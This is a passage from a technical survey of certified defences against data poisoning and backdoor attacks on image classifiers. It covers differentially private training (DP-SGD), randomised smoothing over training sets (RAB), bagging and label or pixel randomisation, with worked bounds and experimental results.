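Differential privacy limits how much one training example can affect the trained model. Researchers developed it to protect personal data. If a hospital's model would be nearly the same without a certain patient's record, the model reveals little about that patient. The same limit applies to a record that an attacker has planted, whatever it contains. This defence assumes nothing about the true labels, unlike the defences of Goldwasser and colleagues that remove a backdoor without detecting it.

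### The definition

Private training is random, so two runs on the same data produce different models. Let $M(D)$ be the random model that comes from training on dataset $D$. The training is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example and every set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

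For example, $S$ could contain all models that classify a certain stickered stop sign as a speed limit. Suppose 1% of training runs on clean data produce such a model. If $\delta=0$, changing one example can raise this share to at most 1.1% when $\varepsilon=0.1$, and to at most 2.7% when $\varepsilon=1$. A positive $\delta$ allows a small additional increase.

Papers differ on what counts as one change. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) counts adding, deleting or altering an example as one change each. When only additions and removals count, as in most of Saxena and colleagues' work, altering an example counts as two changes. An attacker who pastes stickers onto photographs already in the dataset therefore uses up the budget of changes twice as fast as one who uploads new photographs.

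### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary gradient descent puts no limit on the influence of a single example, because an example with a very large gradient can dominate the update. DP-SGD, the usual method of private training for neural networks, changes each step as follows:

1. Draw a random batch in which each example appears with probability $\gamma$, independently of the others.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each example in the batch, and shorten any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$.
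3. Add up the shortened gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the average batch size $B$ and update the parameters.

With learning rate $\eta$, the whole update is

$$\theta\ \leftarrow\ \theta-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_{i\in\text{batch}} g_i\,\min\big(1,\,C/\|g_i\|\big)+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\Big)$$

Saxena and colleagues used $C=1$, $\sigma=3$ and batches of 128 images on average. If a poisoned image has a gradient of length 50, clipping shortens it to 1, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 3. With 50,000 training images, $\gamma$ is 0.00256. Over eight passes through the data, the poisoned image appears in only about eight of the 3,125 batches.

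The image still has a little influence at each step. A privacy accountant, a procedure for adding up these influences, gives $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for the whole run. These values grow with the number of steps and shrink with more noise.

### From one changed example to many

An attacker usually changes more than one example. To bound the effect of $k$ changes, we can make them one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets $D=D_0, D_1,\dots,D_k=D'$ in which neighbours differ in one example. Applying the definition twice gives

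$$\Pr[M(D_0)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\big(e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D_2)\in S]+\delta\big)+\delta$$

and applying it $k$ times gives the group bound

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta$$

The same bound holds with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, twenty changes could raise the 1% in the stop-sign example to about 7.5%, almost entirely because of the factor $e^{2}\approx7.4$. This factor grows exponentially with the number of changes, so the bound is useful only against small amounts of poison.

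### A lower bound on the attacker's cost

Ma and colleagues used this to limit what an attacker can achieve on average. They describe the attacker's goal with a cost $C(\theta)$, which is low when the trained model $\theta$ does what the attacker wants. The attacker knows the data and the training algorithm but not the random noise, and so tries to minimise the expected cost, $J(D')=\mathbb E[C(M(D'))]$. If the cost is never negative and $\delta=0$, then after $k$ changes

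$$J(D')\ \ge\ e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D)$$

The proof expresses the expected cost as an integral, $J(D)=\int_0^\infty \Pr[C(M(D))>a]\,da$. Changing one example can reduce each probability in the integral, and therefore the whole integral, by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Changing $k$ examples can reduce it by at most a factor of $e^{k\varepsilon}$, so the attacker must change at least $\ln(\tau)/\varepsilon$ examples to divide the expected cost by $\tau$.

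For a backdoor, *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the cost as the model's average loss on triggered images with the target label. Suppose this loss averages 5 after clean training, and the attacker wants to lower it to 0.69, the loss of a model that gives the target label a probability of one half. By the bound, the attacker needs at least 20 poisoned examples at $\varepsilon=0.1$ but at least two at $\varepsilon=1$. A real attack may need many more.

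When $\delta$ is positive, the cost also has to have a maximum value $\bar C$, and the bound becomes

$$J(D')\ \ge\ \max\Big\{e^{-k\varepsilon}\Big(J(D)+\frac{\bar C\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\Big)-\frac{\bar C\delta}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},\ 0\Big\}$$

This bound reaches zero after a finite number of changes. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=10^{-5}$ and a clean cost equal to the maximum, that number is 93, and from then on the theorem no longer rules out a perfect attack.

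Ma and colleagues also attacked two other kinds of private training, one that adds noise to the training objective and one that adds it to the finished model. Their attacks worked once they poisoned enough examples, but did less damage than the theorem allows. Either better attacks exist or the bound overstates the damage possible against these learners.

### A certificate for one prediction

A defender often wants to know whether poisoning could have changed a particular prediction. Suppose an input $x$ can be classified only as "stop" or "speed limit", and let $p$ be the probability that training on the defender's data produces a model that classifies $x$ as "stop". The certified prediction is the class with the higher probability.

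Take $p=0.9$ and $\delta=0$. The probability of "speed limit" is 0.1, and by the group bound $k$ changes can raise it to at most $0.1\,e^{k\varepsilon}$. The probability of "stop" is therefore at least

$$1-0.1\,e^{k\varepsilon}$$

The prediction stays "stop" as long as this exceeds one half, which means $e^{k\varepsilon}<5$, or $k\varepsilon<\ln5\approx1.61$. This allows one changed example at $\varepsilon=1$ and 16 at $\varepsilon=0.1$.

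Applying the group bound directly to "stop" gives a weaker result. It shows only that the probability of "stop" stays above $0.9\,e^{-k\varepsilon}$, so the guarantee covers just five changes at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The bound limits relative changes, so it is tighter when applied to the less likely outcome.

The number of certified changes depends on both $\varepsilon$ and $p$:

| Top-class probability | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
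|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 16 | 160 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 39 | 391 |
| 0.999 | 6 | 62 | 621 |

Sixteen images are 0.03% of the CIFAR-10 training set, whereas the purification experiments described earlier usually poisoned 5% to 20%. At $\varepsilon=8$, certifying even one change would require a top-class probability above 0.9998.

With more than two classes, the top class may win without a majority. Xie and colleagues therefore compare the probability of the top class, $p_A$, with that of the runner-up, $p_B$. In the worst case, the attacker lowers the first and raises the second by the same factor. The prediction holds for every $k$ below

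$$K=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{p_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{p_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0$ and two classes with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this certifies only 10 changes instead of 16, because it does not use the constraint that the probabilities add up to one. It does better when the wrong answers are spread over many classes. With $p_A=0.6$ and $p_B=0.05$, it certifies 12 changes, while requiring a majority would certify only two.

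This guarantee applies to a fixed input. It can cover a photograph that already carries a trigger of any size, but a certificate for the plain photograph does not extend to the triggered one. Xie and colleagues note that their theorem applies to both clean and triggered inputs, but they compute certified accuracy on clean ones.

### Why one trained model is not enough

The probability $p$ describes outcomes across repeated runs of private training, each with new noise and new random batches. If a single trained model classifies the sign as "stop", $p$ could still be 0.99, 0.6 or much lower, so one model does not give a useful certificate.

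To estimate $p$, the defender has to train many models on the same data and count their predictions. Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models to compute certified accuracy. Suppose 900 of 1,000 models predict "stop". The Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions that Saxena and colleagues use, then gives a lower bound on $p$ of about 0.87 at 99.9% confidence. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, using this bound instead of 0.9 reduces the number of certified changes from 16 to 13. Even if all 1,000 models agreed, the lower bound would be 0.993, and the defender could certify at most 42 changes.

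A defender who deploys only one of these models may not get the certified prediction. After 16 changes at $\varepsilon=0.1$, that model's probability of a wrong answer could be as high as 0.495, even though the majority of a large number of models would still be right.

Private training still limits the risk for a single model. After five changes to the training data, the probability that the model answers "speed limit" is at most 16.5%. However, this bound describes the training procedure, and the defender needs many training runs to establish the original 10%.

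Repeated training also gives up much of the privacy, because every run uses the same sensitive data. By the basic rule for combining runs, releasing 1,000 models has a total $\varepsilon$ 1,000 times that of releasing one. The robustness certificate is unaffected because it depends on the $\varepsilon$ of a single run, but a company cannot assume it has both the certificate and strong privacy.

### Analysing all the changes at once

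The group bound uses only $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and treats $k$ changes as $k$ successive worst cases. Accounting for how DP-SGD works gives a better bound. Poisoned examples affect a step only if at least one of them is in the batch, which happens with probability $1-(1-\gamma)^k$. For ten poisoned examples and $\gamma=0.00256$, this probability is only 2.5%.

In *Enhancing the Antidote*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2023) used the random sampling and Gaussian noise of DP-SGD to certify individual predictions. They claimed guarantees more than twice as large as earlier ones. Rose and Oprea say this extends Ma and colleagues' result from overall accuracy to individual predictions through a better analysis of group privacy.

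Saxena and colleagues found an error in that analysis. It assumes that all the poisoned examples together can shift the sum of gradients by at most $C$, but clipping applies this limit to each example separately. If ten poisoned images land in one batch, they can shift the sum by up to $10C$. The bound can therefore understate the attacker's influence, and the claimed doubling needs to be rechecked.

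They also corrected the bound, which for $k$ changes keeps the probability $1-(1-\gamma)^k$ but now divides the noise level by $k$. The corrected bound is safe but pessimistic, because it treats any batch with at least one poisoned example as though it contained all $k$. With ten poisoned examples, about 99% of the batches that include any of them include just one.

### Privacy profiles

Saxena and colleagues avoid this pessimism by giving every possible number of poisoned examples in a batch its actual probability. If the attacker removes $r_-$ examples and adds $r_+$, the worst-case effect of one step is the difference between two mixtures of normal distributions:

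$$P:\ \ I+\sigma Z,\quad I\sim\text{Binomial}(r_-,\gamma);\qquad Q:\ \ -J+\sigma Z,\quad J\sim\text{Binomial}(r_+,\gamma)$$

Here $I$ and $J$ are the numbers of removed and added examples that end up in the batch, and $Z$ is standard normal noise. Each of these examples moves the sum by the maximum length that clipping allows, scaled here to 1. The easier it is to tell $P$ from $Q$, the more the attacker can influence the step.

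The second improvement uses more than one pair $(\varepsilon,\delta)$. The same training run satisfies the definition for many pairs, with a larger $\delta$ allowing a smaller $\varepsilon$. The *privacy profile* $\delta(\varepsilon)$ gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for each $\varepsilon$. An existing numerical method combines the effects of all the steps into a profile for the complete run.

The effect of using the whole profile is easiest to see through an approximation. When $\sigma/\gamma$ is large, as it is here, Saxena and colleagues observe that a DP-SGD step behaves much like adding plain Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma/\gamma$. After $T$ steps, $k$ additions or removals are then about as easy to detect as a shift of

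$$\mu_k=\frac{k\,\gamma\sqrt T}{\sigma}$$

in the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. A two-class prediction with top-class probability $p$ is certified while $\mu_k<\Phi^{-1}(p)$, with $\Phi^{-1}$ defined as before. For eight passes through CIFAR-10 with the settings above, $\mu_k$ is about $0.048k$. These are the resulting certificates at $p=0.9$, along with what the group bound gives for two pairs that describe the same run:

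| Description of the training run | Certified additions or removals |
|---|---|
| $\varepsilon=0.15$, $\delta=0.00001$ | 10 |
| $\varepsilon=0.03$, $\delta=0.008$ | 24 |
| Whole profile | 26 |

The first pair has a $\delta$ small enough to protect personal records. The second would be a poor privacy guarantee for 50,000 people, but it gives a much better certificate. A defender who applies the group bound to the pair from a privacy report may therefore miss more than half of the available protection.

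In general, let $p_1$ be a lower bound on the probability of the top class and $p_2$ an upper bound on that of the runner-up. The prediction is certified if

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\big(p_1-\delta(\varepsilon)\big)+\max_{\varepsilon}\,e^{-\varepsilon}\big(1-p_2-\delta(\varepsilon)\big)\ >\ 1$$

The first term is the lowest probability to which the attacker can reduce the top class. The second is the lowest probability to which the attacker can reduce the chance that the answer is not the runner-up. If the two terms add up to more than one, the top class is still more likely than the runner-up. The maximisation also covers negative values of $\varepsilon$, which give the bound $1-0.1\,e^{k\varepsilon}$ from the two-class example.

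For a budget of $R$ additions and removals, the defender checks the condition separately for each of the $R+1$ combinations, from $R$ additions and no removals to no additions and $R$ removals. Merging the combinations' profiles first would be simpler, but it would combine the worst features of different attacks into one that no attacker could carry out. For DP-SGD, Saxena and colleagues show that the separate checks give the best certificate possible without more information about how the models make their predictions.

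### Covering the trigger as well

The guarantees so far assume that the attacker changes only the training data. To cover triggers in the test input as well, Saxena and colleagues combine private training with Gaussian noise on that input, as in the certificates for finished models described earlier. Both private training and the input noise make the prediction random. The privacy profile of the combined procedure limits the effect of changing the training data and the test input together, which gives the joint guarantee.

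With the Gaussian approximation, the two effects combine like the sides of a right triangle. If the trigger has length $d$ and the test noise has standard deviation $\sigma_{te}$, a two-class prediction is certified while

$$\sqrt{\mu_k^2+\Big(\frac{d}{\sigma_{te}}\Big)^2}\ <\ \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For the CIFAR-10 settings above and $p=0.9$, the right side is 1.28. The certificate covers 26 changed examples without a trigger, and 16 with a trigger whose length equals the standard deviation of the noise. It covers none if the trigger is longer than 1.28 times that standard deviation.

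At $\sigma_{te}=0.5$, the longest trigger it could cover is therefore about 0.64. The "x" of five white pixels on a handwritten digit has length 2.2 and would need much more noise, which would make the digit harder to recognise and probably lower $p$.

Saxena and colleagues tested DP-SGD against poisoning alone, and then with noise on the test input. They fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. For the joint threat, they trained for eight passes on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10. They plot certified accuracy without stating exact values, and report that their analysis of DP-SGD certified more than the earlier accounting did. Longer training weakened the certificates. This fits the approximation, in which the number of certified changes falls from 26 after eight passes to 19 after fifteen if $p$ stays the same.

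They also considered an attacker who can change each of $R$ training images only slightly. The defender then also adds noise to the training images themselves. With enough noise, a slightly altered image often looks the same as the original with different noise, so the change affects training less. Their theorem multiplies the privacy profile by the total variation distance between two normal distributions whose means are $r$ apart, where $r$ measures the size of the change. If $r$ is half the standard deviation of the noise, this factor is about 0.2.

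The proof appears to hold only if $r$ is the combined length of all the changes. If the attacker can move each of $R$ images by $r$, the combined length can be as large as $r\sqrt R$, so the factor should be larger. The MNIST experiments limit the change to each image separately, so their certificates are worth rechecking. This problem does not affect the results for additions and removals.

### Attackers in federated learning

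In federated learning, one attacker may control a device with thousands of training examples, so a guarantee for each example would be of little use. Xie and colleagues therefore also use *user-level* differential privacy, in which two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in one user's data.

In each round, a trusted server selects some users and receives their updates to the model. It shortens any update that exceeds a maximum length, adds the updates together and adds Gaussian noise. A malicious user may poison the data on their device or alter their update directly. In the experiments, attackers multiplied their updates by 50, but the guarantee still held because the server shortened these updates to the same maximum length. The certificate covers a number of malicious users, whatever they do with their data.

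The same theory applies to individual examples, but only if the attacker follows the private training procedure. This assumption is reasonable if the device runs a fixed program and the attacker can only change the data it reads.

Xie and colleagues tested user-level privacy with 200 users on distinguishing the digits 0 and 1. At $\varepsilon=0.63$, clean accuracy was 97% and the certificates covered at most about four malicious users. This limit comes partly from $\delta$, which they set to 0.0029. Even if every model were completely confident in the right answer, so that $p_A=1$ and $p_B=0$, their formula would give a limit of $K\approx4.5$, so better models alone could not extend the certificates to five users.

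As users' datasets became more dissimilar, the shared model became less accurate and less confident, and the certificates covered fewer attackers. The number covered also depended on how the server shortened the updates. A fixed limit on the whole update worked best on the digits, while a limit based on the median length of the updates did better on CIFAR-10 and a set of Twitter posts. These methods had the same $\varepsilon$, so the difference came from how well the models learned.

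### What private training costs in accuracy

Clipping and noise make learning harder. In the CIFAR-10 setup above, the clipped gradients of 128 images add up to a vector of length at most 128. ResNet18 has about 11 million parameters, so noise with a standard deviation of 3 in each coordinate has a length of about 10,000. The noise points in a random direction and partly averages out over many steps, but more steps weaken the privacy guarantee.

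More noise strengthens the certificate only if the models remain confident. Doubling $\sigma$ from 3 to 6 would raise the certified number from 26 to 53 if the top-class probability stayed at 0.9, but only to 28 if the extra noise lowered that probability to 0.75.

Xie and colleagues found this trade-off in their experiments. An intermediate value of $\varepsilon$ certified robustness against the largest number of malicious users. That value was 0.63 on the digits, 0.15 for telling airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10, and 0.22 for classifying Twitter posts as positive or negative. The lower bound on the attacker's cost, however, kept improving as $\varepsilon$ fell. It measures how far the attacker can move the model from its behaviour after clean training, even if that behaviour is already poor.

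The 97% accuracy at $\varepsilon=0.63$ is encouraging, but it comes from one of the easiest tasks in image recognition, so we can't infer from it how much accuracy a ten-class photograph classifier would keep at the same $\varepsilon$, let alone at the smaller values needed to certify dozens of changes.

Pretraining on public data reduces the accuracy lost to private training. The network already has features that distinguish edges, textures and objects, so it has less to learn from noisy gradients. Saxena and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet, and Xie and colleagues fine-tuned a CIFAR-100 model for their CIFAR-10 experiments. Saxena and colleagues didn't test an otherwise identical network without pretraining, so their results don't show how much accuracy pretraining recovered.

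They made two other changes to preserve accuracy. They used 50 altered versions of each image in a step, a technique from earlier work on private training. They also kept the pretrained network's batch normalisation, which rescales its internal features, but froze the statistics it uses. Normally these statistics come from the current batch, so one poisoned image could affect the gradients of all the others, and clipping its own gradient would not limit that influence. Freezing the statistics prevented this and gave much better accuracy than a common replacement that normalises each image separately.

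The certificate does not cover poisoning in the pretraining data, because it compares private training runs that start from the same pretrained network and differ only in the data used afterwards. Suppose a backdoor in that network makes it classify stop signs with a sticker as speed limits, and private fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in place. The certificate could still correctly guarantee that poisoning the fine-tuning data won't change the prediction for a stickered sign, since the prediction would be wrong with or without that poison. The defender has to trust the public data and whoever trained the starting network, or find a separate defence for that stage.

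## Randomised smoothing over the training set

DP-SGD adds noise to the gradients during training, whereas randomised smoothing can add noise to the training data beforehand and leave the training algorithm unchanged. The earlier certificates for finished models smoothed only the test input, so they could not show that poisoning had no effect. Here the defender smooths the whole procedure that takes a training set and a test input and returns a class.

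Qiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cert-SSBD*, credit a 2020 paper by a different Wang and colleagues with first applying smoothing to backdoors, though without a comprehensive evaluation. Weber and colleagues developed the idea into a full training method, RAB, which works as follows:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of every training image, and leave the labels alone.
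2. Train a model on the noisy dataset.
3. Repeat both steps $N$ times with new noise.
4. Run all $N$ models on the test input and count the votes for each class.
5. From the counts, compute a lower bound $p_A$ on the top class's true vote share and an upper bound $p_B$ on the runner-up's.
6. Convert $p_A$ and $p_B$ into a certified radius. If it is smaller than the attack the defender wants to cover, give no answer.

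The defender trains the models once and can then use them for any number of test inputs.

### The Gaussian certificate

A dataset of $n$ images with $d$ pixel values each is a single point in a space of $nd$ dimensions. If the attacker adds $\delta_i$ to image $i$, the attack moves that point by a total distance of

$$R=\sqrt{\sum_i\|\delta_i\|_2^2}$$

Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so only this distance matters. Along the direction of the attack, the noise is normally distributed, and the attack shifts its mean by $R/\sigma$ standard deviations.

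The defender knows the vote shares but nothing about how the learner reaches its answers. In the worst case, the learner gives the top class exactly on those noisy datasets that the attack makes rarest. The top class's share then falls to $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-R/\sigma\big)$. The runner-up's share can rise to at most $\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B)+R/\sigma\big)$. The top class is still ahead if

$$R\ <\ \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

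This is the formula for smoothing a test input, applied to a much longer vector. Weber and colleagues also prove that the formula is the best possible without more information about the learner.

Suppose $\sigma=0.5$ and the vote shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.2816$, the radius is $0.25\times2.563\approx0.6408$. If each change has length 0.1, then $m$ changes have a combined length of $0.1\sqrt m$, which stays below the radius for up to 41 changes. A single change of length 1 exceeds the radius.

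RAB's certificate covers changes to 41 training images. The test input, including its trigger, stays fixed, so this is the same-input promise. For the joint promise, the defender must also add fresh noise to the test input for every vote, and the trigger's length then counts towards the total. The same radius would then cover changes to 40 training images plus the trigger on the test input, as long as each change has length at most 0.1.

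The two datasets in the proof have the same labels, so the certificate does not cover false labels. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who flips labels could still harm a system protected by RAB.

Other kinds of noise give different certificates. If the defender adds uniform noise from an interval of width 1, and the attacker changes one pixel by 0.1 in each poisoned image, the same vote shares certify the prediction against four poisoned images. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation would certify it against 13. If the attacker changes any pixel by more than the width of the interval, the noisy clean and poisoned datasets can never coincide, so uniform noise gives no certificate.

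### How RAB performed

Weber and colleagues started from pretrained networks and fine-tuned them on 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training data, which is only 60 and 50 images. For ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they used 1%. They trained 1,000 models on each of the first two datasets and 200 on ImageNette, with $\sigma=0.5$ on MNIST and 0.2 on the others. The triggers changed one pixel, four pixels or the whole image, always with a total length of 0.1. The results for the one-pixel trigger were:

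| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training | 92.7% | 59.9% | 93.0% |
| Clean accuracy, RAB | 92.6% | 56.7% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy on triggered images, RAB | 41.2% | 42.9% | 38.6% |
| Certified accuracy on triggered images, RAB | 23.5% | 24.5% | 15.9% |
| Accuracy on triggered images, Activation Clustering | 64.3% | 31.4% | 44.7% |

The last three rows cover only triggered images that had fooled an ordinary model, so ordinary training would score 0% on them. Activation Clustering, which deletes training images with unusual internal features, did better than RAB on two of the datasets but gives no guarantee.

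RAB lost little clean accuracy, but the triggers were very faint. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a one-pixel trigger of length 0.1 changes that pixel by a tenth of its range. The "x" of five white pixels has 22 times that length.

The number of models also limits the certificate. As with private training, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models gives a lower bound of only 0.993 on the top class's share. The certified radius therefore cannot exceed 1.23 with $\sigma=0.5$, or 0.49 with $\sigma=0.2$. The smaller radius covers at most 24 changes of length 0.1. This limit explains why certified accuracy falls abruptly to zero beyond a certain radius in the plots.

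Models trained only on noisy images do badly on clean ones. RAB therefore gives each model one fixed noise vector and adds it to every test input. A hash of the trained model's file determines the vector, so the vector is part of the model's prediction rule and doesn't affect the proof. On ImageNette, adding this noise raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%. These figures are higher than those in the table partly because the table counts only images on which the attack had worked. Using differentially private networks as the individual models brought no significant improvement.

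A defender using a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by a vote among the most similar training examples, can avoid training an ensemble. Weber and colleagues found a way to compute this classifier's smoothed prediction exactly, after rounding distances to 200 levels. On a dataset of emails, their method certified 36.4% of the messages on which a trigger in a single feature had worked. On MNIST it certified only 0.8%, because distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to what an image shows.

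### Why the noise must grow with the amount of poison

If the attacker changes $m$ images by $\varepsilon$ each, the total distance is $\varepsilon\sqrt m$. In a two-class problem with top-class share $p$, the defender therefore needs

$$\sigma\ >\ \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt m}{\Phi^{-1}(p)}$$

Suppose someone has both the clean and the poisoned dataset and tries to tell which one a noisy copy came from. Each changed image gives weak evidence. Over $m$ changed images, the evidence adds up in proportion to $m$, while the random errors partly cancel and grow only as $\sqrt m$. The ratio of evidence to error therefore grows as $\sqrt m$, so the defender has to increase the noise in proportion to $\sqrt m$ to hide the difference. A worst-case learner could exploit the same evidence.

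With $\varepsilon=1$ and $p=0.9$, covering one poisoned image requires noise of about 0.78, covering 100 requires 7.8, and covering 600, or 1% of MNIST, requires 19. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so noise of that size makes the digits unrecognisable, and the models could not reach a vote share of 0.9.

### Training on random subsamples

Subsampling avoids this problem because most models never see most of the poison. In bagging, the defender draws $k$ training examples at random for each model, with replacement, and trains on them without adding noise. Jia, Cao and Gong derived a certificate for the resulting vote in 2021, and Rose and Oprea obtain the same one from their own framework. If the attacker replaces $m$ of the $n$ examples, the prediction is certified when

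$$p_A-p_B\ >\ 2\Big[1-\Big(1-\frac mn\Big)^k\Big]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that a bag contains at least one poisoned example. The certificate assumes that every such bag can switch its vote from the top class to the runner-up. Each switch narrows the gap between the two classes by two votes, hence the factor of two.

For MNIST with bags of 100 images and vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the certificate covers 305 replaced images, about 0.5% of the training set. With bags of 30, it would cover about 1,000 images if the vote shares stayed the same. But the vote shares would probably change, because a model that learns ten digits from 30 images makes more mistakes.

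Bag size also limits how much poisoning can be certified against. Even a unanimous vote is not certified once half the bags contain poison, which happens when the poisoned share of the training set is about $0.69/k$ for bags of $k$ examples, or 0.69% for bags of 100.

Within that limit, the attacker can replace images and labels with anything. If a photograph already carries a trigger, bagging gives the same-input promise for it regardless of the trigger's size or whether the attacker used false labels, whereas RAB's certificate depends on both. Qiao and colleagues call bagging unsuitable for backdoors because it doesn't consider the trigger's size. They are right about the joint promise, since bagging doesn't protect the test input, but not about the same-input promise.

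### Randomising labels and pixel values

Rosenfeld and colleagues (2020) smoothed the labels to defend against an attacker who only flips labels. Before each training run, the defender replaces some labels at random, which makes the attacker's flips hard to distinguish from the defender's own.

Certifying against many label flips takes a lot of label noise. With two classes, if each label stays correct with probability 0.9, certifying even one flip requires a top-class vote share above 0.944. If the probability is only 0.6, a share of 0.9 is enough to certify ten flips, but four labels in ten are then wrong in every training set, and the models must still nearly always agree. For linear regression, Rosenfeld and colleagues replaced the ensemble with an efficient formula that gives a looser guarantee.

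BagFlip, which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni introduced in 2022, combines bagging with random replacement of pixel values and labels. It also randomises the test input, so its certificate can cover a trigger in that input. The certificate counts the values the attacker changes, regardless of the size of each change. The "x" on a handwritten digit counts as five changes, whether the pixels turn white or slightly grey. A faint pattern over the whole image, like Blend's, changes hundreds of values and is very hard to cover.

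BagFlip treats the label as one more feature, so it can certify against false labels only if features and labels have the same number of possible values. Rose and Oprea point out that this excludes ten-class problems with black-and-white pixels.

These methods cover different attacks:

| Method | Changes to training images | False labels | Trigger added to the test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAB | Any number, with limited total length | No | No |
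| Bagging | Limited number, any size | Yes | No |
| Label noise | None | Limited number | No |
| BagFlip | Limited number of images, and of changed values in each | Only if features and labels have the same number of values | Limited number of changed values |

### Combining subsamples with noise

Bagging assumes that one poisoned example in a bag is enough to control the model, even if it differs only slightly from the original. RAB accounts for the size of the change, but trains every model on all the poisoned examples. Rose and Oprea combine the two by drawing a random bag for each model, adding noise to its images and, if false labels are a concern, randomising its labels. They also add noise to the test input to account for a possible trigger.

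Analysing this directly is hard, because there are $n^k$ possible bags. Their solution is to group the bags by $s$, the number of poisoned examples in each. With replacement, $s$ follows a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr[s]=\binom ks\Big(\frac mn\Big)^s\Big(1-\frac mn\Big)^{k-s}$$

If each poisoned image has moved by at most $\varepsilon_f$ and the trigger on the test input has length at most $\varepsilon_{te}$, the total distance for a bag in group $s$ is at most $\sqrt{s\varepsilon_f^2+\varepsilon_{te}^2}$. The next step is to ask how well anyone could distinguish the clean and attacked versions of such a bag after the noise. One measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. For Gaussian noise it is

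$$D_s=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2+\varepsilon_{te}^2}}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

The average of $D_s$ over the binomial distribution limits how far the attack can lower the top class's vote share or raise the runner-up's. The prediction is certified if

$$p_A-p_B\ >\ 2\sum_{s=0}^{k}\Pr[s]\,D_s$$

This example uses bags of 100 images, with 1% of the training set poisoned, $\varepsilon_f=1$ and $\sigma=1$. In the last column, the test input contains a trigger of length 0.5.

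| Poisoned images in the bag | Probability | $D_s$, bagging alone | $D_s$, bagging and noise | $D_s$, with a trigger as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.366 | 0 | 0 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 0.370 | 1 | 0.383 | 0.424 |
| 2 | 0.185 | 1 | 0.520 | 0.547 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 1 | 0.614 | 0.633 |
| 4 or more | 0.018 | 1 | about 0.69 | about 0.71 |
| Weighted average | | 0.634 | 0.288 | 0.382 |

With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the average must be below 0.4 to certify the prediction. Bagging alone fails, and would fail even with a unanimous vote. Adding noise brings the average below 0.4, with or without the trigger. This assumes the noise leaves the vote shares unchanged, but in practice it lowers them.

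Besides total variation, Rose and Oprea use a family of distances equivalent to the privacy profiles of the previous section. Their full calculation with these distances can certify more than the simple condition above. It is still somewhat pessimistic, because it assumes the learner is given the list of examples in the bag, while a real learner is given only the noisy images. BagFlip's certificate is pessimistic for the same reason. Rose and Oprea's calculation reproduces that certificate exactly, and needs less computation when the attacker can change only a few values.

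### Results on digits and small photographs

Rose and Oprea tested the method on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and on a two-class subset of each: the digits 1 and 7, and airplanes and birds. They trained 10,000 models for each digit task and 1,000 for each photograph task. In the backdoor tests, the attacker could change the test input by as much as each poisoned training image. The settings were:

| Dataset | Training images | Images per bag | Noise levels tested | Maximum length of each change |
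|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 300 | 0.75 and 1.0 | 1 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 100 | 0.75 and 1.0 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 and 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Airplanes and birds | 10,000 | 100 | 0.35 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the digits 1 and 7, RAB's certified accuracy was trivial once more than 0.5% of the training images (65 images) were poisoned. The combined method still certified more than 45% of test images at 2% (260 images). Most of the gap arises because the distance the noise must hide grows with the square root of the number of poisoned images a model trains on. Every model in RAB trains on all 260, so the distance is $\sqrt{260}\approx16$. An average bag of 100 contains only two, so the distance is $\sqrt2\approx1.4$.

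This advantage is weaker on harder tasks. A model needs more examples to learn ten kinds of photograph than to tell a 1 from a 7, and larger bags contain more poisoned images. When 1% of the training set is poisoned, a bag contains ten poisoned images on average for CIFAR-10, but only one for either two-class task. Each CIFAR-10 model also has to learn from just 1,000 images, with noise at least half as large as the full range of a pixel.

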